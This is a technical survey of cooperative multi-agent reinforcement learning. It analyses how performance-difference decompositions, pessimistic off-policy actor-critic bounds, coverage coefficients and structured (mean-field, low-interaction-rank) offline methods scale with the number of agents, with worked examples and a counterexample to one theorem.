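Consider two agents who act once and choose 0 or 1. They earn 1 if both choose 0, 0.6 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both currently play 1, and the target is for both to play 0, so the shortfall is 0.4. The lemma divides it as follows, depending on how agent 2 would respond if agent 1 played 0:

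| Agent 2's current policy | Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play 1 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.4 |
| Copy agent 1 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.4 |

In the first row, agent 1 would lose by switching to 0, but agent 2 can improve its response to agent 1 choosing 0. After that, the second row applies and agent 1 gains by switching. As long as the team falls short of the target, the terms have a positive sum, so at least one agent can improve.

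Independent agents cannot do this. Agent 2 has a single policy for all of agent 1's actions and evaluates it against agent 1's current action, 1. Switching to 0 would leave the team 0.6 worse off, so neither agent changes its policy.

Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three agents in a line. The team earns 2 in total if all play 0, and 1.2 if all play 1. If the agents act independently and all play 1, none gains by switching alone. But if agents 2 and 3 each copy the agent before them, agent 1 can move the whole team to the better outcome by changing its own action.

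### Why the agents can update at the same time

Kuba and colleagues used the decomposition differently. Their agents act independently but update one after another, each accounting for the changes earlier agents have just made. In one of their examples, two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −0.25 and 0.25. The reward is the product of the two numbers, so the expected reward is −0.0625. A KL limit of 0.5 lets each mean move by at most 1.

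If both agents take the largest step that looks good on its own, agent 1 moves up to 0.75 and agent 2 moves down to −0.75, so the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If agent 2 waits for agent 1's change, it moves up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94. With exact advantages, the sequential scheme never lowers the team's value. But Kuba and colleagues prove only that its limit points are Nash equilibria when the order of updates is random, and they give no rate of convergence. In the 0-or-1 game above, both agents playing 1 is a Nash equilibrium.

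Zhao and colleagues compute all the critics in a round for the old joint policy, so their agents could update in parallel. The updates don't clash because agent 2 learns a separate response to each of agent 1's actions. In the example with the product reward, agent 2 would learn to shift upwards when agent 1's action is positive and downwards when it is negative.

### The on-policy algorithm and the simulation

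In the basic version of the algorithm, the current joint policy collects the data. In each round, every agent estimates its Q_m and uses it as the critic in a softmax update. By the lemma, the team's shortfall is a sum of N terms, and the mirror descent guarantee bounds each term's average over rounds. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the shortfall from the best joint policy shrinks as K^(−1/2) over K rounds, with constants that depend on the game.

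For example, suppose both agents in the 0-or-1 game start by playing 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the other does, and use softmax updates with exact critics and a step size of 1. Over the first three rounds, agent 1's probability of playing 0 falls from 10% to about 4%, because agent 2 is still learning to answer 0 with 0. The probability then rises, passing 50% after 13 rounds and reaching about 96% after 20. Independent softmax learners with the same start converge to the worse outcome, since playing 0 is the better choice only if the partner plays 0 more than 37.5% of the time.

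The early rounds would be harder with estimated critics, because agent 2 has to learn its response to a 0 from records in which agent 1 plays 0, and at the lowest point these are only about one record in 23. A data distribution that gives more weight to the target's actions would help, which is one reason to want an off-policy version.

Zhao and colleagues compare their algorithm with independent learning in a simulation of a ratio game, which has one state. At each step, the agents' pair of actions determines the reward, given by a matrix R, and the probability that the game ends, given by a matrix S. If the agents choose their actions with probabilities x and y, the expected total reward is xᵀRy / xᵀSy, the average reward per step divided by the chance of stopping. Independent learning had difficulty leaving stationary points, where small changes by either agent bring no improvement, while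 the new algorithm consistently reached higher values.

The printed matrices do not reproduce the values stated in the paper. They give a maximum of 10 instead of 1, and a second value of 1.36 instead of 0.46. If the last entry of R were 0, these values would be 1 and 0.45, so the cause is probably a misprint. One small game can illustrate the failure of independent learning but cannot show how common it is. The simulation also uses the on-policy algorithm, so it provides no evidence about pessimism.

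Zhao and colleagues took the ratio game from work on competitive games. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, proves that two independent learners in a zero-sum game converge to an equilibrium if their learning rates follow a two-timescale rule. Reaching any equilibrium is enough in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value, but not in a cooperative game, where some equilibria can be worse than others.

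### The pessimistic algorithm

The off-policy version gives each agent m a vector of features φ_m(s, a_1, …, a_m), which describes the state, the earlier agents' actions and its own action. The critic is the linear function φ_m · ω_m. The policy uses the same features:

π_m(a_m | s, a_1, …, a_{m−1}) ∝ exp(φ_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) · θ_m).

In round k, the algorithm does the following for each agent m:

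1. It draws states and the actions of agents 1 to m from a fixed data distribution μ_m. It draws the actions of agents m + 1 to N from the current policy π_k, then observes the reward and the next state.
2. It chooses the critic weights ω_m that minimize f(s_0, π_k) + λ · E_m(f), where f = φ_m · ω_m. The first part is the value that f predicts for the current policy at the start state s_0. E_m(f) measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation on the data, and λ sets how much this counts.
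3. It updates the policy by setting θ_m to θ_m + η · ω_m, where η is the step size.

The critic in step 2 follows pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), a single-agent algorithm from 2021. Minimizing the predicted value makes the critic pessimistic, and the Bellman term stops it from departing too far from the data.

To compute E_m(f), the algorithm first takes the mean squared difference between f(s, a_1, …, a_m) and the target r + γ · f(s′, π_k) over all records. Even the true Q_m would have a positive mean squared difference, because rewards and next states are random. The algorithm therefore keeps the targets fixed, finds the function in the class that fits them best, and subtracts that function's mean squared difference. The result is close to zero when f is the true Q_m.

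In a one-step problem with a separate feature for each joint action, the critic has a simple formula. If r̄(a) is the average reward in the log, μ(a) the action's share of the records and π(a) its probability under the current policy, the minimum is at

f(a) = r̄(a) − π(a)/(2λ·μ(a)),

unless this falls below the lowest value that the class allows. The reduction is proportional to the density ratio π(a)/μ(a), which measures how much more the policy relies on an action than the data do.

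For the team at the start of this section, with a third of the records in each logged cell, λ = 10 and a lowest allowed value of 0, the last agent's critic is:

| Current policy | (a1, b1) | (a1, b2) | (a2, b2) | (a2, b1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs equally likely | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Almost always (a2, b2) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |

This critic lowers the values of the actions that the current policy uses and leaves the others close to their averages, whereas a lower confidence bound would reduce an action's value by the same amount in every round. As the team settles on (a2, b2), the critic lowers that pair's value by up to 0.15, but the pair still has the highest score. A larger λ makes the reduction smaller, so λ can grow as more data make the averages reliable.

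The unlogged pair gets the lowest value that the class allows, because a softmax policy always gives it some probability and no record limits how low its estimate can go. With fewer features, the class may also limit the estimate. For instance, if every function in the class is the sum of a row effect and a column effect, the logged averages imply a value of 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the unlogged pair (a2, b1), so it counts as covered. This is right only if the true rewards are also additive, as realizability requires.

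The update in step 3 is equivalent to the softmax update. Multiplying the old policy by exp(η · φ_m · ω_m) and rescaling gives another policy of the same form, with weights θ_m + η · ω_m. Since the actor and the critic share their features, the algorithm doesn't have to fit the new policy to data, and it can discard each critic after using it.

### Why a log is not enough

The first step makes the method off-policy rather than offline because it relies on the sampling oracle, which returns a reward even for joint actions missing from a log, such as (a2, b1).

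A log would be inadequate even if it covered every cell. If the logging policy paired a2 with b2 in 90% of records, the average reward of a2 in the log reflects a teammate who usually plays b2, whatever agent 2 does now. The current policy also changes every round, which makes the data for agents 1 to N − 1 outdated. Only agent N can keep using the same log, because its critic takes the full joint action as input and no later agent's behavior affects the data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that online interaction is unavoidable in this setting.

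That conclusion holds for an algorithm that fits a separate critic to data for each agent, but it does not rule out other designs. A learner could estimate only the last agent's critic from a fixed log, then calculate the others by averaging it over the later agents' current policies. This takes computation but no new data. Kuba and colleagues' practical algorithms similarly estimate one advantage function for the joint action and reweight it with probability ratios to obtain each agent's objective. These algorithms collect fresh data in every round, so they are not offline either, but they show that agents do not need separate critics.

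The telescoping sum behind the lemma holds for any function of the joint action, not just the true Q-function, so the N separate softmax updates would also work with a single pessimistic critic fitted to logged data. This would require a function class for complete joint actions, which Zhao and colleagues already need for agent N.

Teams can in principle learn offline without the sampling oracle, but the algorithm would lose its simple parameter update. The average of a linear critic over the later agents' actions depends on their current policies, so it is generally not linear in agent m's fixed features. The learner would have to store the critics from all earlier rounds or fit each new policy approximately.

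The oracle is a reasonable assumption in a simulator that can return to saved states, and there the method makes good use of old data about which states and actions are worth examining. Using the oracle in a hospital would mean trying new combinations of treatments on patients in every round.

### Acting in order

An ordered policy also constrains how agents act after training, because agent m must know what agents 1 to m − 1 have chosen before it can act. The agents can pass on their choices one by one, so the tenth agent waits for nine others. Alternatively, each agent can calculate the earlier choices itself if it sees the full state, has a copy of the other policies and uses the same random numbers. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes ordered policies as a minimal approximation of centralized learning that goes beyond what decentralized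 learning normally allows.

With exact critics and a fully visible state, a team could remove the dependence after training. In each state, agent 1 takes the action with the highest Q_1, agent 2 takes the best response to it according to Q_2, and so on. Each choice is at least as good as the average it replaces, so by the telescoping sum the joint action has a non-negative advantage. Playing it in every state is therefore at least as good as the original policy, and each agent can store its own part and act independently. With estimated critics, this guarantee no longer holds, because picking the highest estimate favors actions whose values the critic overestimates.

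The conversion is possible because a team that sees the full state always has a deterministic optimal policy, which needs no signals between agents. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives an apparent counterexample in which exactly two of five agents must act. If each agent acts independently with the same probability p, the team succeeds at most 34.56% of the time, at p = 0.4. But the team always succeeds if agents 1 and 2 always act and the others never do. Ordered policies therefore help a team find an optimal policy, but the team can carry out that policy without them.

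When agents see only part of the state, they cannot always make this conversion, and Gupta and colleagues note that conditioning on earlier actions complicates decentralized execution. Their method lets agents act simultaneously, but first gives each agent a summary of how its available actions fit with everyone else's. On coordination tasks with partial observation, it succeeded 80–95% of the time, compared with 10–25% for other methods. Since the summary draws on all the agents' observations, the agents still have to share information before they act.

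Agents may also not need to see every earlier action. Ding and colleagues consider teams whose Q-function is a sum of terms that each involve two agents. They prove that it is enough for each agent to see the actions of earlier agents that interact directly with it or with any later agent. A policy that no agent can then improve, given the actions it sees, is globally optimal. If the agents interact in a line, each needs to see only its predecessor's action.

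The order of the agents can greatly affect the number of links. If nine agents interact only with a tenth, putting the tenth first requires nine links, since the others only have to see what it does. Putting it last requires 45, because every agent must see all the earlier ones. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule.

Leaving out the wrong links brings back the original problem. In the three-agent example, if the middle agent sees the other two agents' actions but they see no one else's, the team can stay at 1.2 instead of reaching 2. For policies in which each agent sees some chosen set of earlier actions, *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves only that policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium.

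## The 2023 error bound compared with single-agent rates

Zhao and colleagues state that their pessimistic multi-agent PPO approaches the best joint policy when the data cover that one policy, with a statistical error that falls as n^(−1/3). The single-agent algorithm they adapt has the same rate. However, the multi-agent version needs new data in every round, and its proof assumes that N separately fitted critics belong to one game, which they generally don't. Treating the team as one large agent gives the same rate from a fixed log, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

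### The theorem

The algorithm runs for K rounds, fits each critic to n samples with d features, and returns the policy of a randomly chosen round. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from the best joint policy is at most a constant times

N/(1 − γ)² · √(log A / K) + C/(1 − γ)² · (d · log(nLR/δ) / n)^(1/3).

The first term is the optimization error, which shrinks with more rounds, and the second is the statistical error, which shrinks with more data. C is a concentrability coefficient, and L and R limit the sizes of the critic's and the policy's weights. The number of states does not appear, so the bound can apply to infinite state spaces.

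Suppose, for example, that there are ten agents with five actions each, γ = 0.9, d = 100 and C = 2. The total reward is at most 10, and the target error is 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires about 1.6 million rounds and 800 million samples per critic. These are worst-case figures, so an actual problem may need far fewer.

### The proof

The proof follows the one in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) for the single-agent algorithm PSPI. Let π_k be the joint policy in round k, f_k its critic and J(π) the true value of a policy π. The critic minimizes f(s_0, π_k) + λ · E(f), where E(f) is the measured Bellman error.

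1. The true Q-function has a small measured Bellman error. With high probability, it is at most e, which is of order d · log(nLR/δ)/((1 − γ)²n).
2. The true Q-function is one of the candidates, so the critic's objective is at most J(π_k) + λe. Since E(f_k) is never negative, the critic overrates the current policy by at most λe. Since f_k is never negative either, E(f_k) is at most e + 1/((1 − γ)λ).
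3. Now keep the transitions of the game but change its rewards, so that f_k becomes the exact Q-function of π_k. The new reward is f_k minus the discounted average of f_k at the next state. It differs from the true reward by the Bellman error of f_k. Let J_k(π) be the value of π in this altered game.
4. Step 2 gives J(π_k) ≥ J_k(π_k) − λe. The shortfall J(π*) − J(π_k) is therefore at most [J_k(π*) − J_k(π_k)] + [J(π*) − J_k(π*)] + λe.
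5. The multi-agent performance difference lemma splits J_k(π*) − J_k(π_k) into N parts, one for each agent. The mirror descent guarantee limits the average of each part over the K rounds, and the total is at most 2N/(1 − γ)² · √(2 log A / K).
6. J(π*) and J_k(π*) are the values of the same policy under the same transitions, so they differ only through the rewards. The difference is the average Bellman error of f_k under the occupancy of π*, divided by 1 − γ. It is at most of order C/(1 − γ) · (√e + √(1/((1 − γ)λ))).

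Step 6 is why covering the optimal policy is enough. The policies π_k may visit states and actions that the data barely cover, but pessimism already limits how much the critic can overestimate their value.

The last step is to choose λ. A larger λ increases the λe term and reduces the term in step 6. The two balance when λ is proportional to e^(−2/3), which leaves an error of order e^(1/3).

The λ printed in the main theorem is missing a power of 1 − γ. Substituting it into the proof gives a term of order (1 − γ)^(−3) · (d/n)^(1/3), which is ten times the stated size at γ = 0.9 if C is close to 1. The appendix's version for general function classes uses λ = e^(−2/3)/(1 − γ), as PSPI does, which gives the stated dependence on the horizon.

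### General function classes

In the general version, each critic comes from a finite class of at most |F| functions. The statistical term becomes

C/(1 − γ)² · (K · log(|F|/δ) / n)^(1/3),

plus terms for how far the class is from realizability and completeness. More data do not remove these extra terms.

The number of rounds K now appears in the statistical error. Each policy is a softmax of the sum of all earlier critics, so there are up to |F|^K possible policies, and the bounds in the proof must hold for all of them. More rounds therefore reduce the optimization error but increase the statistical error. The best choice of K is of order n^(2/5), which gives a rate of n^(−1/5). Linear features avoid this problem because a sum of linear critics is still a linear function with d weights.

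For PSPI, the factor K comes from reusing one fixed dataset, on which all the later policies depend. The multi-agent algorithm can avoid this factor by collecting new data after fixing π_k, because the bounds then only have to hold for that one policy in that round. K then appears only inside a logarithm, and the rate for general classes is also n^(−1/3). Zhao and colleagues used the more cautious bound from the single-agent analysis.

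### What the coefficient measures

Write T_π f for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for policy π, so that f − T_π f is the Bellman error of f. The coefficient C is the largest value of

‖f − T_π f‖ under the optimal policy's occupancy ÷ ‖f − T_π f‖ on the data,

over all agents, all critics in each agent's class and all policies in the policy class. The norm is the root mean square.

Only the optimal policy's occupancy appears in the numerator, which justifies the name single-policy coverage. But the maximum is over every policy the algorithm might evaluate, because step 6 involves the Bellman error of f_k for the current policy π_k. Xie and colleagues note that PSPI therefore requires a slightly stronger condition than their other algorithm, which is intractable but needs the ratio only for the Bellman equation of the target policy.

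The stronger condition often adds no further requirement. The density ratio limits how much any function's mean squared error can grow, regardless of the function's policy. With linear features and a complete class, f − T_π f is linear in the features, so it is enough to compare the data with the optimal occupancy in every feature direction, a comparison that does not depend on π.

The maximum over agents also requires no extra coverage when coverage is measured by the density ratio. Agent m's critic takes only the actions of agents 1 to m as input, so its density ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for full joint actions and can't exceed the largest of them. Data that cover the last agent's critic, which takes every agent's action, therefore cover the other critics too.

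C is a ratio of norms. Xie and colleagues use a ratio of squared norms, but their bound contains its square root, so the two bounds depend on coverage in the same way. C is at most the square root of the density ratio. The required sample size grows as C³, or as the density ratio to the power 1.5 when C equals this maximum. In that case, if the density ratio rises from 20 to 100, the theorem requires about 11 times as much data, compared with five times in the tabular single-agent bound.

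This exponent is partly a result of choosing λ without knowing C. A learner that knew C could multiply λ by C^(2/3), and balancing the terms again would give an error proportional to C^(2/3) instead of C. The sample size would then grow as C², which is linear in the density ratio, as in the tabular case.

The denominator of C uses the samples instead of the distribution μ that generated them, so C varies with the samples drawn. With a separate feature for every pair of state and joint action, C is infinite if the samples miss any pair that the optimal policy visits. The theorem is therefore most informative when n is large enough for the samples to resemble μ.

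### Why the statistical term has no factor N

The statistical errors from fitting N critics don't accumulate in the proof because step 3 constructs a single altered game for all the critics, and step 6 compares that game's rewards with the true rewards only once.

Such a game exists only if the critics are consistent. In any one game, agent 1's value for an action is the average of agent 2's values over agent 2's current responses. But the algorithm fits each critic separately, on different data and with its own pessimistic reduction, so the critics generally violate this condition, and the proof does not address this.

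The disagreement can make the algorithm fail. In the following example, two agents each act once. Agent 1 has n actions, where n is the number of samples; one is "go" and the rest are safe. Agent 2 can help or block. Blocking after "go" gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

| Joint action | True average reward | Records in agent 2's data | Average in agent 2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
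| Safe, either response | 0.7 | about n/2 | 0.7 |
| Go, help | 0.9 | about n/2 | 0.9 |
| Go, block | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

If μ gives the last row a share of 1/n, there is about an 11% chance that the data contain exactly one such record and that it paid 1. The algorithm then behaves as follows:

- Agent 1 starts with a probability of 1/n for "go", so the current policy almost never reaches the last row, and the pessimistic reduction there is close to zero. Agent 2's critic gives blocking about 1 and helping about 0.9, and agent 2 learns to respond to "go" by blocking.
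- The oracle draws agent 2's responses from its current policy when it produces agent 1's data. These data correctly show that "go" earns 0.6 at first and 0.3 later. Agent 1 therefore keeps to the safe actions.
- Since agent 1 avoids "go", the pessimistic reduction for blocking stays negligible and agent 2 never corrects its mistake.

The team earns 0.7 instead of 0.9, no matter how many rounds it plays. The same construction produces this shortfall for every n, with the same 11% chance. The data cover the optimal policy well, with C about √2, and three features are enough because all the safe actions can share one. The theorem's bound tends to zero as n and K grow, with K growing faster than log n, so it cannot hold here, where the loss stays at 0.2.

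In this example, agent 2's critic values "go" at about 1 and agent 1's critic values it at 0.3, but no single game has both values. A learner that treated the pair as one agent would not stay stuck. Blocking would look attractive, so the learner would play "go" more often. The pessimistic reduction would then grow, and the learner would switch to helping.

Zhao and colleagues' model has fixed rewards, but random transitions to better or worse states would have the same effect as the example's random reward. The example also assumes that agent 2 uses the same data in every round, which is possible for the last agent and which the proof allows. With new data in every round, the lucky record would average out here. New data might also fix the problem in general, but showing that would require a different proof.

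Keeping separate critics adds N − 1 terms to the bound. Each measures the disagreement between two neighboring critics at the states and earlier actions that the optimal policy visits. Even if each term were as small as a single estimation error, their sum would multiply the statistical term by a factor of order N. Single-policy coverage does not guarantee that these terms are small, because they also depend on the later agent's current responses, such as blocking, which the optimal policy never uses.

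The simplest fix is to use the design suggested earlier for learning from a log, which fits only the last agent's critic and averages it to get the others. The critics are then consistent by construction, step 3 is valid, and the statistical term has no factor N. But the averaged critics are generally not linear, so if the learner reuses one log, the factor K from the general version returns and the guaranteed rate drops to n^(−1/5).

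### How many samples in total

Taking the theorem as stated, an error of ε requires the following, up to constants and logarithms:

- K of order N² · log A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds;
- n of order C³ · d / ((1 − γ)⁶ε³) samples per critic.

The n in the theorem is the size of one critic's dataset in one round, and every agent except the last needs a new dataset in each round. The number of oracle queries is therefore (N − 1)Kn + n, or roughly NKn, which is of order

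N³ · C³ · d · log A / ((1 − γ)¹⁰ε⁵).

Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds and 8 times as many samples per critic, or 32 times as many queries. The error therefore falls only as the inverse fifth root of the amount of data collected. In the example with ten agents, the total is about 13 quadrillion queries.

Reusing data for several rounds would reduce this number. In one softmax update, an agent's probability for any action changes by a factor of at most exp(√(log A/(2K))). With ten agents and 1.6 million rounds, the probability of any joint action therefore changes by less than 1% per round. The learner could reuse a dataset for about 140 rounds by weighting each record by the ratio of new to old probabilities, and no weight would exceed about 2.7.

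The number of rounds for which a dataset remains usable grows as 1/ε, so the total would grow as ε⁻⁴ instead of ε⁻⁵. The total might also include additional factors of N, because the later agents' policies would then depend on the data the learner reuses. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this variant.

### The team as one agent

A team with a common reward can be treated as one agent with A^N actions, so PSPI applies to it directly. The comparison here combines the two published bounds and does not appear in either paper.

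The learner fits one critic for the full joint action to a fixed log and applies the softmax update to joint actions. The statistical error is again of order C/(1 − γ)² · (d/n)^(1/3), where C and d now refer to the joint action only. There is only one critic, so the altered game in step 3 always exists. The log also remains valid in every round, because the joint action includes every agent and no agent outside it can change behavior.

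Even the optimization error is smaller in the single-agent bound. The logarithm of the number of joint actions is N · log A, so the error is of order √(N · log A / K)/(1 − γ)². Zhao and colleagues add up N separate guarantees, so their bound has a factor of N instead of √N and needs N times as many rounds to reach the same error.

| | Zhao and colleagues' theorem | PSPI with joint actions |
|---|---|---|
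| Rounds | N² · log A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | N · log A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Rounds in the example | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
| Samples in total | about NKn | n |
| Samples in the example | 13 quadrillion | 800 million |
| Data | new oracle queries in every round | one fixed log |
| Scores to compute for one joint action | NA | up to A^N |
| Scores in the example | 50 | 9,765,625 |

The last two rows show the advantage of the decomposition. With linear features, storing and updating the policy takes little memory and computation in both cases. But drawing a joint action from a softmax over A^N possibilities generally requires computing all A^N scores, whereas an ordered policy needs only NA.

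The learner also needs the policy during training, because the Bellman error contains the critic's average over the current policy at each record's next state. Computing this average exactly would take up to A^N terms for an ordered policy too. But one sampled joint action per record is enough, because sampling only adds noise to the regression targets, and the measured Bellman error already subtracts the effect of such noise.

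The decomposition is unnecessary when the features of a joint action are a sum of separate features for each agent, because the joint softmax then splits into N independent ones and requires computing only NA scores. This assumes that the value of one agent's action never depends on what the others do, which excludes most coordination problems.

*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) makes a related comparison for a method in which a leader chooses a shared signal and each agent responds to it. The paper estimates that the work required for one training cycle grows with the number of signals plus N times the number of actions per agent, instead of with the number of joint actions. This estimate is informal and does not cover the number of cycles needed.

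*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) treats a team as a single agent when the objective is the average reward per step. The single-agent guarantee of reaching the global optimum then applies to a central policy that sees the whole state and picks joint actions. Earlier analyses of policies that see only local states proved just that the gradient becomes small, and the paper shows that such policies can't be guaranteed to reach the optimum in general.

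### Better rates for the same data

Single-agent algorithms can improve on the exponent 1/3. Xie and colleagues had already obtained a rate of n^(−1/2) for their intractable algorithm, which searches all candidate policies for the one with the highest pessimistic value. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same rate under similar assumptions for an algorithm with a regularized critic like PSPI's. They call this surprising because the earlier analysis had suggested that regularization required more data.

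If the horizon H in their bound corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), the sample size in the example falls from 800 million to about 4 million for linear features. For general function classes, the number of possible policies still grows with the number of rounds. Balancing the two errors gives a rate of n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/5).

These improvements apply automatically to a team that acts as one agent, but not to the multi-agent algorithm, because a sharper analysis of a single critic would not make N separately fitted critics consistent with each other. If all critics were averages of a single critic, as in the repair described above, the improved analysis would probably carry over, at least if the learner collects new data in each round.

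### Where the number of agents enters

Zhao and colleagues describe the number of samples their on-policy algorithm needs as polynomial in the number of agents, N. Whether this also holds for the pessimistic version depends on d and C. With a separate feature for every state and joint action, the last agent's critic has d = S · A^N features, so the theorem's sample size is exponential in N. For ten states, ten agents and five actions per agent, d is about 98 million. The theorem is useful only when a small set of features describes the values of all joint actions.

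When there are few enough states to list, a penalty based on visit counts avoids this dependence on d. The tabular single-agent rate of √(S · C*/((1 − γ)³n)), where C* is again the single-policy coefficient, also holds for a team because a team always has a deterministic optimal joint policy. The number of joint actions then appears only inside a logarithm, where it contributes at most N · log A.

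With ten states, C* = 4, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1, the tabular bound requires about 40,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues' theorem, with a separate feature for each joint action and C = 2, requires about 780 trillion samples for each critic.

The single-agent lower bound also applies to team problems. Any single-agent problem with A^N actions can be written as a team problem in which each of N agents chooses one base-A digit of the action's number, because a team's rewards and transitions may depend on the joint action in any way. A learner that solved every team problem with fewer samples than this bound could therefore solve every such single-agent problem with equally few, which would contradict the bound.

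Dividing the update among agents therefore reduces the computation needed to use policies, but it cannot reduce the number of samples needed in the worst case. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample requirement depends on the number of agents, N, only through C*, which can grow exponentially with N when the logged agents act at random.

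## 2021 to 2026: limiting the cost of many agents

The coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even when the log covers each agent's own actions well. Several papers avoid this growth by assuming that agents are interchangeable, or that payoffs are sums of terms that each involve only a few agents. Under either assumption, a record of one joint action also gives information about other joint actions. Neural-network methods instead adjust the penalty or cap the critic's values. Their difficulties with large teams come partly from poor coverage and partly from optimization.

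### How coverage grows with the team

Suppose ten agents generated the log, each choosing uniformly at random from four actions. If the target is a deterministic joint policy, each agent's density ratio is only 4. But the target joint action makes up 4^(−10) of the data on average, so its density ratio is 4^10 = 1,048,576, and a log of a million records contains it about once.

Penalizing whole strategies does not change this number. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* states that unilateral coverage grows as the sum of the action counts. That describes how many joint actions need records, but the coefficient is still 1,048,576 here.

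The density ratio allows for any possible pattern of errors. A restricted function class rules out most patterns. Let e(a) be the difference between the learned and the true payoff of joint action a, and suppose both payoffs are sums of one-agent terms. Then

e(a) = c + g_1(a_1) + … + g_10(a_10),

where each g_i averages to zero over agent i's four actions. Because the agents acted independently, the products of different terms average to zero over the log. The mean squared error on the log is therefore c² plus the mean squares of the ten g_i.

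A function g_i that averages to zero is most concentrated on the target action when it equals 3 there and −1 at the other three actions. Its square at the target is then 9 and its mean square is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, so the ratio is 3. The constant c has a ratio of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio for the whole sum is at most the sum of the ratios, 1 + 10·3 = 31. The sum reaches this bound when c = 1 and every g_i has this form, because the error at the target and the mean square on the log are then both 31, and the ratio is 31²/31 = 31.

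Pairwise payoffs add 45 terms g_ij(a_i, a_j), each with a ratio of at most 3·3 = 9, so the total is 1 + 30 + 45·9 = 436. Adding terms for all larger groups gives (1 + 3)^10, the original density ratio.

| Most agents in one term | Largest growth in squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 436 |
| 3 | 3,676 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 |

These figures hold only under both assumptions. If the true payoff contains a three-agent term and the learner fits only pairs, more data will not remove the resulting error. If the logged agents always copied each other, the log would contain only four joint actions, and the learner could not separate one agent's contribution from another's. The coefficient would therefore be infinite even for one-agent terms.

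### Interchangeable agents

In *Pessimism Meets Invariance* (2021), Chen, Li and colleagues considered large populations of interchangeable agents. In this mean-field model, all agents follow the same policy, and an agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on the distribution of the other agents' states. With 100 other agents and ten states, there are 10^100 combinations of states but only about 4 trillion distributions.

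Their algorithm, SAFARI, reduces the problem further. It assigns features to each combination of an agent's state s, another agent's state s′ and the first agent's action a, then averages them over the other agents. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in this average, so the reward is the average of some function w(s, s′, a) over the other agents, a pairwise payoff with the same w for every pair. With ten states and four actions, w has 400 values, however many agents there are. A reward of this form can include a crowding penalty proportional to the share of agents in the same state, but not a bonus that agents receive only if more than half of them are in that state.

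The rest follows the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues, with kernel regression in place of linear regression. After n episodes the error is of order H²·d_eff/√n, where d_eff measures the complexity of the function class. The number of agents does not appear in this expression, but the theorem requires each record to include the states of at least log(2/δ) other agents, which means six agents for 99% confidence.

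The general bound of Chen, Li and colleagues averages the penalty over the optimal policy's occupancy, so it needs only what they call a weak coverage assumption, that the data contain enough information about the optimal policy. Their 1/√n rate also requires the data to cover every feature direction by at least a fixed amount. This is impossible with infinitely many directions, because the feature vectors have length at most 1. The rate therefore applies only to finite sets of features, although the paper also states it for kernels with infinitely many features.

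In the experiments, 15, 30 or 100 agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. SAFARI learned from 500 episodes generated by a converged policy from COMA, an online method, and performed about as well as COMA at all three sizes. Imitating the data would also have done well, so the experiment shows that SAFARI can run with 100 agents but doesn't show that pessimism helps when the data are poor.

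### Interaction rank

*Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that agents are interchangeable and limits how many of them interact at once. A function f(x, y_1, …, y_W) has interaction rank K if it is a sum of terms that each depend on x and at most K − 1 of the y's. For agent i's reward, x is its own state and action, and the y's are those of the other W = N − 1 agents. At rank 1, the other agents do not affect the reward. Rank 2 includes polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games.

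Every term includes agent i, so there are fewer pairs than in the team example. With ten agents and four actions, the largest growth in squared error at rank 2 is 4·(1 + 9·3) = 112 instead of 436.

Their distribution-shift theorem covers any log in which the agents acted independently. If no agent's density ratio exceeds C, the mean squared error of a rank-K function grows by at most a constant times

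(2W)^(2(K−1)) · C^K.

For a general function, the growth can be C^N. The proof also splits the error into parts that average to zero and bounds each part separately. This is looser than necessary, because the mean squares of the parts add up to the mean square of the whole error. For the ten-agent example, the formula gives 5,184, while adding the mean squares gives C + W·C² = 148.

The algorithm, called decentralized regularized actor-critic, works as follows:

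1. It fits each agent's reward by least squares within a low-rank class, and each agent's transition probabilities by maximum likelihood.
2. In each round, it uses this model to calculate the value of each agent's own actions, given the other agents' current policies.
3. Each agent updates its policy by mirror descent, with a penalty for moving away from the logging policy.
4. The output is an equal mixture of the joint policies from all rounds, which approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium.

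The penalty is the χ² divergence of the new policy p from the logging policy ν, which is the average of (p/ν − 1)² under ν. It is 3 for an agent that switches from choosing uniformly among four actions to always choosing one of them. Each agent's update involves only its own actions, so the computation doesn't have to enumerate the joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

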